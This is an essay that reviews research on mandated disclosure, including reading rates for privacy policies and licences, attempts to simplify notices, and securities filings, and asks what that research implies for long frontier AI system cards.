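# What Research on Mandated Disclosure Implies for Long AI System Cards

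## Mandated disclosure and frontier system cards

Mandated disclosure rules require one party to publish or hand over standard information so that other people can make better decisions. Lenders state their interest rates, carmakers put fuel economy on a sticker, and drug makers print side effects. In California, anyone who sells a casket with a sealing device has to tell the buyer that no scientific evidence shows it will preserve the body. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the economics and psychology of such rules, includes the casket rule in a very long list of examples. Legislators like disclosure because it leaves everyone free to choose. A restaurant that posts calorie counts may go on selling the same food, and diners who don't care can ignore the numbers.

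A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes with a model on its abilities, its risks, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards around it. Cards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now run to dozens or hundreds of pages. Privacy notices, share prospectuses and drug labels became long before system cards did, and researchers have studied who reads them and what changes as a result. How much of that evidence applies to system cards depends on how similar they are to these earlier documents.

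### Why governments require disclosure

The economic case for mandated disclosure requires both that the seller knows more than the buyer and that the two want different things. A car dealer, for example, knows more than the customer about how safe the cars are, while the customer has more reason to care. Buyers then choose badly. Someone tempted by a credit card's low introductory rate may end up paying more than they would on a card with a lower fixed rate. Sellers also make worse products, because a firm earns nothing from quality that customers cannot see and so puts its effort into features they can see.

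Sellers might disclose information without a mandate, and economists have given two reasons to expect it. One is that competing firms advertise their own strengths and their rivals' weaknesses. The other, which Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each worked out in 1981, is that sceptical buyers give sellers a reason to disclose. Suppose used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, sellers can prove quality at no cost, and buyers pay for the quality they expect. If no seller discloses, buyers pay the price of a 50, so anyone with a better car gains by proving it. Buyers then know that the remaining cars are between 0 and 50 and pay the price of a 25, so sellers with cars above 25 gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has not disclosed.

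Loewenstein and colleagues doubt both arguments. Product information is partly a public good, so too few shoppers spend time or money finding out which products are poor when they can copy the choices of those who do. Some features are also hard to make visible. Rivals may share an interest in silence, as when the maker of a low-nicotine cigarette would rather not remind smokers of the harm stronger brands do. Scepticism works only when buyers notice what is missing and assume the worst, and real buyers mostly don't. Film studios skip advance screenings for critics when they expect bad reviews, yet these films at first do better than films that critics saw early and panned. Before the United States required nutrition labels, makers of the fattier salad dressings left their bottles unlabelled, and their sales fell only after labelling became mandatory.

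On this account, a mandate can make up the shortfall if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. All three reviewers strongly advocate disclosure, but they count among its drawbacks the time people need to absorb the information and the attention it draws away from other information. Longer disclosures take more time to absorb and draw away more attention.

### Four links from publication to conduct

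Forcing a firm to publish does not by itself help anybody. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, compared eight American disclosure systems and described an "action cycle" of six stages, from the rule itself to the discloser's reaction. For present purposes it reduces to four links:

1. The discloser, meaning the party that writes the disclosure, gathers true information and publishes it.
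2. The intended reader, meaning the person whose decision the rule aims to improve, reads and understands it.
3. That person decides differently.
4. The discloser notices and changes its conduct.

For example, a payday lender might charge a $52 fee to lend someone $300 for two weeks, until their next wage. The fee is 17.3% of the loan, and there are 26 two-week periods in a year, so the annual percentage rate is about 450%, which is typical for payday loans. The lender's part is to calculate this rate correctly and print it on the contract. The borrower then has to notice the rate and understand what it means for a two-week debt, which is hard because it describes a full year of borrowing. A borrower who understands it might borrow less, or use a credit card at 16%, where borrowing $300 for two weeks costs under $2. A borrower without a card may understand the rate and sign anyway. The lender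 will cut its fee only if enough customers leave and it connects their leaving with the rate.

Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse tested the middle of this chain in an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Payday borrowers already routinely received the annual rate. One group now also saw typical rates for car loans, credit cards and subprime mortgages. Another saw the dollar cost of payday loans lasting from two weeks to three months, alongside the much lower cost of credit card debt. A third learned what share of borrowers end up renewing. The dollar figures had the largest effect on borrowing, though it was modest and only marginally significant. The loan above shows why dollars might work better. Twelve weeks of renewals cost $312, more than the sum borrowed, against about $11 on the credit card. The annual rate was accurate, but restating it in a more usable form changed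 some people's borrowing slightly. Data on borrowers cannot show whether any lender then cut its fees.

Disclosure can fail at later steps even when people read carefully. Carmakers take three or four years to design a model, so a drop in sales of cars that roll over easily cannot quickly produce a safer one. Readers may also act on the information in ways that defeat its purpose. Congress wanted nutrition labels to lower the risk of heart disease, but a shopper may use them to choose low-calorie cookies that are high in saturated fat. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish rules that have effects, meaning that they change decisions, from effective rules, which achieve their purpose. They found that the effective rules were generally those whose information had become part of the everyday decisions of readers and, in turn, of disclosers, a quality they call embeddedness.

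A disclosure can still do some good when its intended reader never opens it, and much of the argument about system cards depends on how. An intermediary, such as an analyst, doctor, journalist or rating body, reads a disclosure and passes on its substance, so with a good one the public needs only the summary. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) give such third parties a large role but warn that their agendas may differ from those of the people they claim to represent.

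Discloser response is a change in the discloser's own conduct caused by having to publish, whether or not readers react. Energy labels on appliances are a fairly clear example. The evidence that shoppers respond to them is weak, but there is much stronger evidence that manufacturers do. So many European appliances reached the A grade that regulators had to add A+ and A++. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the telltale heart effect, after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. They guess that sellers overestimate how closely anyone is looking, and wonder whether the effect will last once sellers realize this.

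The American rule on hazardous chemicals at work combines the two routes. Workers have done little with the information, which Fung and colleagues attribute partly to workers having few other jobs to go to and little power over conditions. The legal scholar Cynthia Estlund judged that the rule affected employers' decisions more than employees', and had more effect where a union could interpret the technical material. Disclosure can also change the discloser's behavior for the worse. In experiments by Daylian Cain and colleagues, advisers stood to gain from misleading the people they advised. Disclosing that interest left the advisers better off and their clients worse off than keeping it secret, apparently because the advisers felt that clients who had been warned could look after themselves.

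### From model card to system card

The system card descends from the model card, a record of one or two pages. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model should come with one. It would have nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They had narrow models in mind, and their worked examples were detectors of smiles in photographs and of toxic comments. They wanted results broken down by group, mainly because a model can perform well on average but badly for some group, as commercial face analysis had for darker-skinned women.

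"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists intended readers ranging from engineers and policymakers to people affected by a model's errors. It stresses that buyers could compare models more easily if every developer filled in the same short card.

Meta introduced the term "system card" in February 2022. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Meta reasoned that products often combine several models and that the same image classifier can serve different purposes, such as flagging harmful posts or helping to rank a feed. OpenAI told the agency that a model's effects also depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and that outsiders could reasonably expect to hear about those too. These additions are all sensible, but they make system cards longer.

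The developer writes the card and usually releases it with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is organised around evaluations, which are pre-release tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. It starts with the tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling severe risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. The general-access form has extra safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

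Outsiders can check some statements in a system card more easily than others. Economists distinguish facts like a calorie count, which a laboratory can confirm, from claims that nobody can check, like a doctor's stated belief that a clinical trial would suit you. Forcing people to publish claims of the second kind achieves little, because readers cannot tell which are true. A score on a public test is close to a calorie count, at least for someone with access to the model. The Opus 5 card's statement that Anthropic judged an earlier model to pose "very low alignment risk" (roughly, that it was very unlikely to do harm by acting against its developer's intentions) is closer to the doctor's opinion, though readers can at least examine the tests behind it.

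Model cards grew from one or two pages to 319 by June 2026, the length of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Cards were already hard to compare well before that. NTIA found in 2024 that developers cited the same paper by Mitchell and colleagues as their template but filled it in very differently. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, to the half percentage point, while the card for its successor mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. A reader could not tell whether such a gap reflected the model or a decision by executives. NTIA compared the burden on users to that of dense privacy disclosures. Researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards were "incredibly important" but were not serving users or affected communities.

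Intermediaries for system cards have already appeared. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz begins his coverage of the model by reading the card on his readers' behalf, as he usually does with new models.

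### Partly voluntary, partly required

No law required developers to write the early system cards. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would be more open about testing, risk management and the limits of their systems. Graham responded in *Disclosure Dilemmas* by warning that disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer. More companies signed voluntary safety commitments at Seoul in May 2024.

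Since January 2026, the law has required some of what system cards contain. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model, and large frontier developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card that contains the required items counts as compliance. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed disclosure laws for frontier AI. In Lawfare's view, the California law makes what a few developers already did mandatory for the rest.

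The comparison with older mandates is imperfect because a developer could probably meet California's list in a few pages, which makes most of a 300-page card voluntary. Evidence on how firms behave when a statute dictates the content applies fairly directly to the required part. The economics of voluntary disclosure, in which firms choose what to show and readers overlook what is missing, is a better guide to the rest. The intended reader also differs. Loan disclosures are for borrowers, whereas California's law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), has companies disclose evidence about AI risks so that government bodies can verify it and legislators can write better policy later. On that reading, a card that no customer opens could still serve its purpose if California officials read it.

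### Two claims to test

Critics of long disclosures often make two claims together, both when they attack particular documents and when they argue against mandated disclosure in general.

One objection to mandated disclosure is that long disclosures go unread. This counts against a document only if its intended readers skip it or fail to understand it, and no intermediary conveys its main points to them. Reading rates, comprehension tests and changes in people's choices are all relevant evidence.

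A second criticism of long disclosures is that they protect the discloser more than they inform the reader. Loewenstein and colleagues describe corporate filings, the standard example, as packed with abstruse text that companies write to guard against liability. Firms often over-warn, listing so many risks that the important ones are hard to find. An AI developer might want a long system card to protect it from lawsuits or from the charge that it hid something, or to give it a reputation for candour. Reading rates are little evidence of whether a card serves these purposes. The useful evidence is what the developer knew and left out, where it placed the bad news, and whether anyone independent could check the disclosure.

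Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Manufacturers improved their appliances even though hardly any shopper reads the technical file behind an energy label. A hundred professional investors might read a prospectus carefully even though the company's lawyers wrote most of it.

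## Privacy notices

A privacy notice, or privacy policy, explains what data a website or app collects about people, what it does with the data and who else gets it. American companies started posting them in the 1990s, mostly without being legally required to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, worried that legislation would stifle the young internet. It instead pressed companies to publish their practices, in the hope that visitors would favour the sites with the best ones. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) cites a 1998 report for the agency, which found that 92% of American commercial sites collected data and only 14% gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. In later surveys more sites had a policy each year, and by that measure the approach was succeeding.

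The evidence on whether visitors read privacy policies is unusually good because people view them on a screen, so researchers can record who opens a policy and how long it stays open.

### How long reading would take

McDonald and Cranor asked how long it would take an American to read, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visited. The policies of the 75 most popular sites ranged from 144 to 7,669 words. A typical policy had 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a normal speed for someone with a high school education.

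The number of sites was harder, because nobody had measured how many different ones a person visits in a year. Nielsen, the audience research company, had monthly figures. The average user visited 119 sites at home and 66 at work, and 14 of these appeared in both counts. Splitting the 14 equally gives 112 and 59. Multiplying by twelve would count every favourite site twelve times, so McDonald and Cranor needed a discount for repeat visits, which they took from weekly figures. At home people visited 40 sites a week. That would make 160 in four weeks if none were repeats, but the monthly count was only 119, or 74% of that. For work the figure was 66%. The estimate is then:

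- at home, 112 sites × 12 months × 0.74 ≈ 995 sites a year
- at work, 59 sites × 12 months × 0.66 ≈ 467 sites a year
- together, 1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

That is 40 minutes a day, slightly more than half the time people then spent online. With shorter policies and fewer sites the total falls to 181 hours, and with longer policies and more sites it rises to 304. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its table.) The least certain part of the estimate is the discount, which describes how much one week's browsing overlaps with the next. McDonald and Cranor applied it to months without knowing whether months overlap as much. Even if the true number of sites were half their estimate, the reading would still take about 120 hours.

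Few people would read every word, so McDonald and Cranor also timed skimming. They gave 212 people one of six policies online and dropped 44 whose times were implausible. The first question asked for the company's street address, which was always in the last few lines. Finding it took about six minutes, which comes to 154 hours a year across all the sites (range 81 to 293). For policies of about 2,500 words, people took a median of 23 to 24 minutes to answer all five questions, which included whether the company could put them on a marketing list. That is more than twice the time it takes to read one straight through, so the reading estimate of 244 hours is probably too low for anyone who wants to understand the policies.

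McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading privacy policies would cost the country $781 billion a year, when online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion. Most of that cost is working time, which they valued at twice the wage, but leisure time alone came to $164 billion at a quarter of the wage. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017) reports that Cranor told a conference she doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading policies, even though she studies them for a living. She called a model that expects consumers to do so "really unworkable".

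### How many people read

Defenders of fine print have long argued that most people don't need to read it. If enough customers read the contract and would walk away from bad terms, a seller that can't tell who they are does better to offer everyone good terms. Economists call these readers the informed minority. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) looked for them among people shopping for software, where the contract is a licence that sets out what the buyer may do with the program.

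The researchers had a record of every web page that a representative panel of American households opened in January 2007. About 45,000 of the panel's users visited at least one of 66 software companies that let shoppers open the licence before buying but didn't force them to. In 120,545 visits to the companies that charged for their software, people opened a licence 55 times, or about once in 2,200 visits. Many visitors were presumably just browsing, so the researchers also combined each person's visits to a company over the month and looked at the 3,534 cases that reached the checkout. The shopper had opened the licence in six of them, or 0.17%. Across all visits to the companies that charged, the median time on a licence was 29 seconds, while the average licence would have taken eight to ten minutes to read.

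So few readers are unlikely to make a seller offer better terms. Suppose a program costs $100 and good terms, such as a year of technical support, cost the seller $20 a copy. Bakos and colleagues estimated roughly this proportion from the prices that software companies charged for support. For every 1,000 customers, good terms would cost the seller $20,000, while bad terms would lose at most the one or two customers who read them, or $100 or $200 in sales. Readers would have to make up about a fifth of all customers before good terms paid for themselves. The published version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covered 90 companies and again found one or two readers per 1,000 shoppers.

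Few shoppers seem to have learned about the terms from an intermediary either. Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular consumer and technology sites that could have carried such information, and found three shoppers who had opened a page about licence terms. At least on the sites these people used, software licences had hardly any equivalent of the reviewers who now read system cards. The licences may still have been decent, since Bakos and colleagues note that a company may offer decent terms to protect its reputation, but the findings rule out readers as the reason in this market.

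Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used similar browsing data and found that more prominent licences were read only slightly more often. People who did read them were just as likely to buy when the terms heavily favoured the seller. This is arguably a bigger problem for disclosure than the low reading rate, because disclosure had reached these people.

People seem to treat privacy policies the same way they treat licences. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist, and 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, his summary of the experiment, Obar (2016) reports that those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. They spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which allowed NameDrop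 to pass data to employers and the National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Obar reports that 98% missed these clauses.

Sovern points out that the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. Students signing up for an unknown service as part of a study may have little reason to be careful, but age doesn't seem to explain the result. When Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over, 77.6% agreed to the policy without opening it, according to the Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

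### Whether shorter notices help

The obvious remedy is to make the notices shorter and clearer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, law professors at the University of Chicago, ran an experiment to test it. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that privacy disclosures are useless, and the two expected readers to be suspicious if the results supported that view. They therefore circulated the paper before collecting any data, according to the law school's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

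*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that simplifying a privacy notice had little or no effect on what people understood, what they revealed or what rights they thought they had. The study used an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, presented as research on sexually transmitted diseases. Before answering, people saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. One version followed all the standard advice, with clear titles, concrete examples, active language and a readable font, and another followed none of it. The terms were deliberately bad, stating that the researchers would sell people's answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. Short warning boxes listing the least expected practices worked no better than the other simplified versions. People said they were satisfied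 with the notice, including those who had seen only the blank screen.

Ben-Shahar (2017) later told Congress that simplification had "been tried for decades and failed". One experiment cannot support so broad a claim. His respondents had come to fill in a survey and could not choose another one with a better privacy policy. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a guide for British businesses that draws on six online experiments, lists both shorter terms and simpler language under "mixed evidence".

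A newer experiment distinguishes understanding a notice from acting on it. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of young children to decide whether their child could use a learning website. Each parent saw the site's privacy policy in one of six forms, then took a six-question quiz that required at least five correct answers to pass.

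| Form of the policy | Parents who passed at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% |
| Key terms highlighted, with explanations alongside | 20.8% |
| Plain text, then a slideshow with a minimum time per slide | 41.7% |
| Highlighted, one section per page, with a minimum time per page | 30.6% |
| Highlighted with explanations, one section per page, with a minimum time per page | 14.5% |

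The median parent spent 10 seconds on the plain text and 70 seconds on the version with slides. Each group had only about 50 parents, so the exact order of the versions means little, and only the difference between the slideshow and the bottom row remained significant after statistical correction. Still, slowing people down probably helped more than highlighting. Despite the short reading time, more than 80% of answers from parents in the plain-text group agreed with the statements that they had fully read the policy and that they understood it.

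Understanding the policy made no visible difference to whether parents consented. In the three groups where parents could consent regardless of their quiz score, 107 of the 110 who failed and 31 of the 32 who passed did so. However, the website was harmless, and the policy may have contained nothing worth refusing.

Clearer disclosure has done better where the terms are few and the choice is about money. In *When Disclosure Works Too Well*, Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler (2026) had more than 3,500 people choose between $100 gift cards with different fees and waiting times, as part of their pay. Some had to click to see the terms, some saw them in a block of text, and some saw the main ones set out prominently. Marotta-Wurgler said in an interview for Consumer Finance Monitor's *When Consumer Protection Disclosures Work Too Well* that the first two formats were "basically as good as nothing".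 When one card was plainly the best, the prominent terms led more people to pick it and narrowed the gap between richer and poorer participants.

The gap widened when people had to choose between paying a fee to get the money at once and waiting about two weeks for a cheaper card. Prominent terms made better-off participants more likely to wait, but did not have the same effect on people short of money, who more often paid for immediate access. In some cases the fee amounted to borrowing at more than 200% a year. Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler suspect that the words about getting money now set off financial worry, which narrows attention to immediate needs. Stressed participants did report more stress after seeing the prominent terms and did somewhat worse on a mental task. A person with an overdue bill might also have good reason to pay $10 for quick cash, so the researchers raised the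 fee to $40, and the pattern remained. That makes a purely rational explanation harder to believe, though leaving some debts unpaid for two weeks costs more than $40.

Short privacy labels can work in a similar way when people can compare alternatives. In one of the studies Cranor described in 2017, people choosing between Android apps saw a brief "Privacy Facts" notice for each and tended to pick the apps that looked more protective. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents had nothing to compare, which may partly explain why the simpler notices had so little effect.

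### Length after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, was supposed to make privacy notices easier to use. Article 12 requires companies to inform people in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Articles 13 and 14 list what the notices must include, such as the purposes of collecting the data, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. A company's lawyers can easily tell whether a listed item is missing, but whether a notice is "concise" is a matter of opinion, so companies have predictably put completeness ahead of brevity.

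Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared versions of 6,278 English-language policies from before and after the law. On average, the policies of websites popular in the EU grew 35% in word count, and those in a worldwide sample grew 25%. Some of the added text was useful, since many more policies now covered how long companies keep data and how users can get access to it. But while about 25% of the EU policies became more specific about the company's practices, almost 23% became less specific, often because they now covered more practices in vaguer terms. People who were shown screenshots of the old and new policies found the new EU ones slightly more attractive and cleaner, though the researchers had asked them not to read the text.

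Privacy policies were getting longer well before the GDPR. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected more than 50,000 policies from 1996 to 2021, mostly from popular sites, and found that their average length had quadrupled since 2000 and doubled in the last ten years. It rose markedly after both the GDPR and California's privacy law of 2020. By March 2019 the average policy in her collection had about 3,600 words. At McDonald and Cranor's reading speed and number of sites, reading policies of that length would take about 350 hours a year, up from 244. Policies on less popular sites are shorter. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), which draws on a million documents, reports a median of 876 words in 2009 and 1,522 in 2019, with faster growth after the GDPR.

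Legal texts can also grow longer without a new disclosure law. In a study that the Consumer Law & Policy Blog summarised, Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Brendan Taylor followed 264 software licences from 2003 to 2010. The average licence grew by several hundred words and became more favourable to the seller.

Wagner concludes that the new laws have not substantially improved privacy and have mostly produced bloated policies that describe more invasive practices. The claim about privacy is hard to establish from the policy texts alone. If a policy first mentions location tracking in 2019, the company may have started tracking that year, or it may have been doing so since 2012 without disclosing it. In the second case, the law has served the purpose of disclosure by exposing an old practice, even though the policy now looks worse.

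### Notice and consent

Unlike a loan disclosure, a privacy notice usually asks for consent as well as informing the reader, either through a button or through a sentence saying that anyone who uses the site accepts the policy. This combination, known as notice and consent or notice and choice, makes users responsible for looking after their own interests. If a user who clicked "I agree" later objects to the company's practices, the company can reply that the user accepted them, which it could not do if it had only published them.

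American contract law supports that reply. As Bakos and colleagues explain, buyers have a duty to read standard contracts, and the law treats them as having agreed to any reasonable terms whether or not they have read them. Courts strike down some terms that are hard to find or grossly unfair. McDonald and Cranor mention companies that take unread policies as proof that users don't care about privacy, but their own estimate of reading time suggests a simpler explanation, which is that users don't have time to read them. Obar, who also found that users left policies unread on NameDrop, called notice and choice "a great place to start, but a terrible place to finish".

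People seem to accept responsibility for what a privacy policy permits even where the law would not impose it. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans extracts from policies covering Facebook's use of facial recognition and Google's analysis of email content. Some read older, vague wording that a court had considered inadequate, and others read newer wording that described the practices plainly. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account, the wording made no measurable difference. Many participants, including those who had read the vague version, found the practices highly intrusive but believed they had agreed to them.

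The company also designs the banner that asks visitors to accept cookies, the small files that sites use to track them. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the design of these banners in *Designing Consent*. Without any manipulation, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. When an option took extra clicks to reach, users shifted strongly towards the easier ones. The consent a company records therefore depends partly on how it laid out the banner.

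Some legal scholars want to let companies rely on consent only if they can show that the person understood the important terms. The GDPR already requires companies to prove that a person consented, but not that the person understood. Ma and colleagues tested the stricter rule on 151 of the parents in their study, who had to pass the quiz before they could consent and got a second attempt if they failed. Only 67 passed. A company that applied this rule with the same results would turn away more than half of its willing customers, so few companies are likely to adopt it voluntarily.

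### People who do read privacy policies

Privacy policies have readers besides users, and a few of them, most importantly the FTC, have more power than any user. When American companies could still choose whether to post a policy, the FTC treated a company that broke its published promises as having deceived the public. As McDonald and Cranor put it, a policy, "once published, ... became enforceable".

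In 2005 the FTC extended this idea to a company that had made no promise. CartManager supplied shopping-cart software to online shops, which had promised their customers not to sell their data. CartManager rented out the customer lists without telling anyone. It had no privacy policy of its own to break, so the FTC accused it of violating the shops' policies and called this an unfair practice rather than a deceptive one. CartManager settled. The case was based on what the shops had published and would have been just as strong if no customer had read the policies.

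Researchers also read privacy policies, increasingly with software. Wagner cites one project that compared mobile apps with their policies and found that 40% of the apps behaved in ways that didn't match. Another found misleading statements in 14% of app policies, such as definitions that contradict a term's normal meaning. This work needs the detail that ordinary users skip. A researcher who records an app sending location data to an advertiser can check that against a policy's statement about sharing location data with advertisers, but a statement that the company values your privacy gives them little to check.

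Attempts to convey the substance of privacy policies to users have gone less well. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites, gave its seal to sites that met basic standards, but one study that McDonald and Cranor cite found that sites with the seal typically had less protective policies than sites without it. A standard called P3P, introduced in 2001, let websites publish their policies in a form that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. In principle, this would have made length irrelevant. But no government required P3P, and few sites adopted it. Many P3P policies contained errors that nobody corrected.

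Enforcement also has a gap, because it punishes companies for broken promises but not for bad terms. The safest policy for a company is therefore one that promises very little. Wagner found many policies that allow sharing data with unnamed third parties or give no specifics about security. If a real company had used Ben-Shahar and Chilton's notice, the FTC could hardly have called it deceptive, because it said openly that the data was for sale.

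## Securities prospectuses and annual reports

Unlike privacy policies, company filings have many readers who earn a living by studying them, and these readers' trading affects the price that other investors pay. A company that offers shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, which describes its business, finances and risks. Once the shares trade publicly, the company must also file an annual report, known as a 10-K, and shorter quarterly reports with the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus requirement comes from the Securities Act of 1933, and the annual and quarterly reporting requirements come from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

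Ordinary investors mostly do not read these documents. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) cites an industry survey in which two-thirds of investors did not read the prospectus before buying shares in a mutual fund. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counts requests to EDGAR, the SEC's online database, from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average public company's annual report only 28.4 times on the day it appeared and the day after. The median company had nine requests on the first day, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2018). These counts exclude people who read filings through commercial services such as Bloomberg, so they especially understate reading by professionals.

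*The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* (Drake, Roulstone and Thornock, 2015) found that the average EDGAR user opened it very few times a quarter, while a small number used it almost daily and looked at many filings. *Who Pays Attention to SEC Form 8-K?* (Ben-Rephael, Da and colleagues, 2018) found that institutional investors pay more attention than usual when a company files an 8-K, a short report of a single event, while retail investors show no obvious reaction.

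### How a filing reaches the share price

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and a note deep in its annual report discloses that a customer who accounts for a tenth of its profit is leaving. An analyst at an investment fund reads the note and calculates that the shares are now worth about $45. The fund sells its shares and may also sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Other professionals who read the note do the same. They have a reason to keep selling as long as anyone will pay more than $45, so the price falls to about that level. Someone who buys a week later without reading the report pays about $45 instead of $50.

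Gilson and Kraakman (1984), in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, called this professionally informed trading. Prices adjust more slowly this way than they do to a Federal Reserve announcement, which nearly all traders hear at once, but much faster than they do to inside information, which outsiders have to guess from managers' trades. A fairly small number of professionals can move the price of an actively traded share within minutes or hours.

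Those professionals will read reports only if they can profit from it. If the fund in the example sold 50,000 shares at an average of $47 before the price fell to $45, it avoided a $100,000 loss, which pays for the analyst. The buyers bore that loss instead. If the price had dropped to $45 the moment the report came out, reading it would have earned nothing and nobody would have bothered. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument in 1980. It implies that a share price can never reflect all public information perfectly, so some investors will always trade at a slightly wrong price.

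A price that reflects public information can still be wrong. *Market Efficiency after the Financial Crisis* (Gilson and Kraakman, 2014) distinguishes informational efficiency, where prices respond quickly to new public information, from fundamental efficiency, where prices match the present value of what the investment will pay out. Researchers can test informational efficiency fairly directly, but they can test fundamental efficiency only against rough models because they cannot observe an investment's true value. Gilson and Kraakman argue that better disclosure and cheaper trading still move prices toward true value.

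The mechanism also depends on active trading, so it is weakest for the prospectus, the document that the 1933 law was about. A company and its bankers set the price of a new issue before it trades on the open market. Thinly traded shares have a similar problem, because their price can hardly respond to news if nobody trades them for a week.

Buyers of mortgage-backed securities had even less protection before the 2008 crisis. These bonds paid investors out of thousands of home loans. For most of the period there was no secondary market in which sceptics could sell them and push the price down, and some of the information needed to value them cost too much to collect. Many professionals relied on credit ratings instead. Gilson and Kraakman blame the losses partly on the poor incentives of intermediaries, including the rating agencies, which the issuers paid. Expert readers therefore give everyone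 else limited help unless they can afford to collect and analyse the information and have a way to act on it.

### Whether the laws of the 1930s helped investors

Analysts might have managed well enough with what companies chose to publish. In 1964, the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that the 1933 law had done little for investors. He compared large new share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955, measuring how each did against the market over five years. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth relative to the market in the first year. Buyers who held their shares longer did better in the later period than in the 1920s, but Stigler gave this little weight. He also found that returns varied less between issues after the law, and suggested that the SEC had simply kept risky new companies out.

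A depression and a world war separate Stigler's two periods, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. In 1989, Carol Simon returned to the question and separated issues by where they traded. New companies whose shares traded outside the New York Stock Exchange had been bad investments before the law, and their returns improved after it. The Exchange already demanded some disclosure, and average returns on issues listed there hardly changed. This suggests that the law helped most with the issues investors had known least about.

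George Benston's 1973 study of the 1934 law had a better design. The law required companies on the New York Stock Exchange to publish their sales, which about 62% of them already did. Benston compared the shares of these companies with the shares of those that didn't. If the new figures were valuable to investors, the two groups should have behaved differently once the law took effect, but he found no meaningful difference in returns or risk. However, his method could detect only the effect of publishing sales. If the law's penalties for fraud made all listed shares equally safer, the comparison would have missed it.

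The strongest evidence in favour of mandates comes from 1964, when Congress extended the 1934 requirements to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers and outside the exchanges. In a 2006 study, Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the affected companies with companies of similar size and valuation that were already on an exchange and already had to disclose. Between the first proposal and the day the law took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5% to 22.1% more than the comparison group. They gained about another 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

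These effects are large, and they are net of shareholders' compliance costs, because share prices reflect a company's costs. But the larger estimate covers almost two years, and other news during that time could have favoured the same companies. The three economists also couldn't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders who had been benefiting from secrecy. They suggest that mandatory disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. That would be a discloser response, and it would help even shareholders who never read the disclosures.

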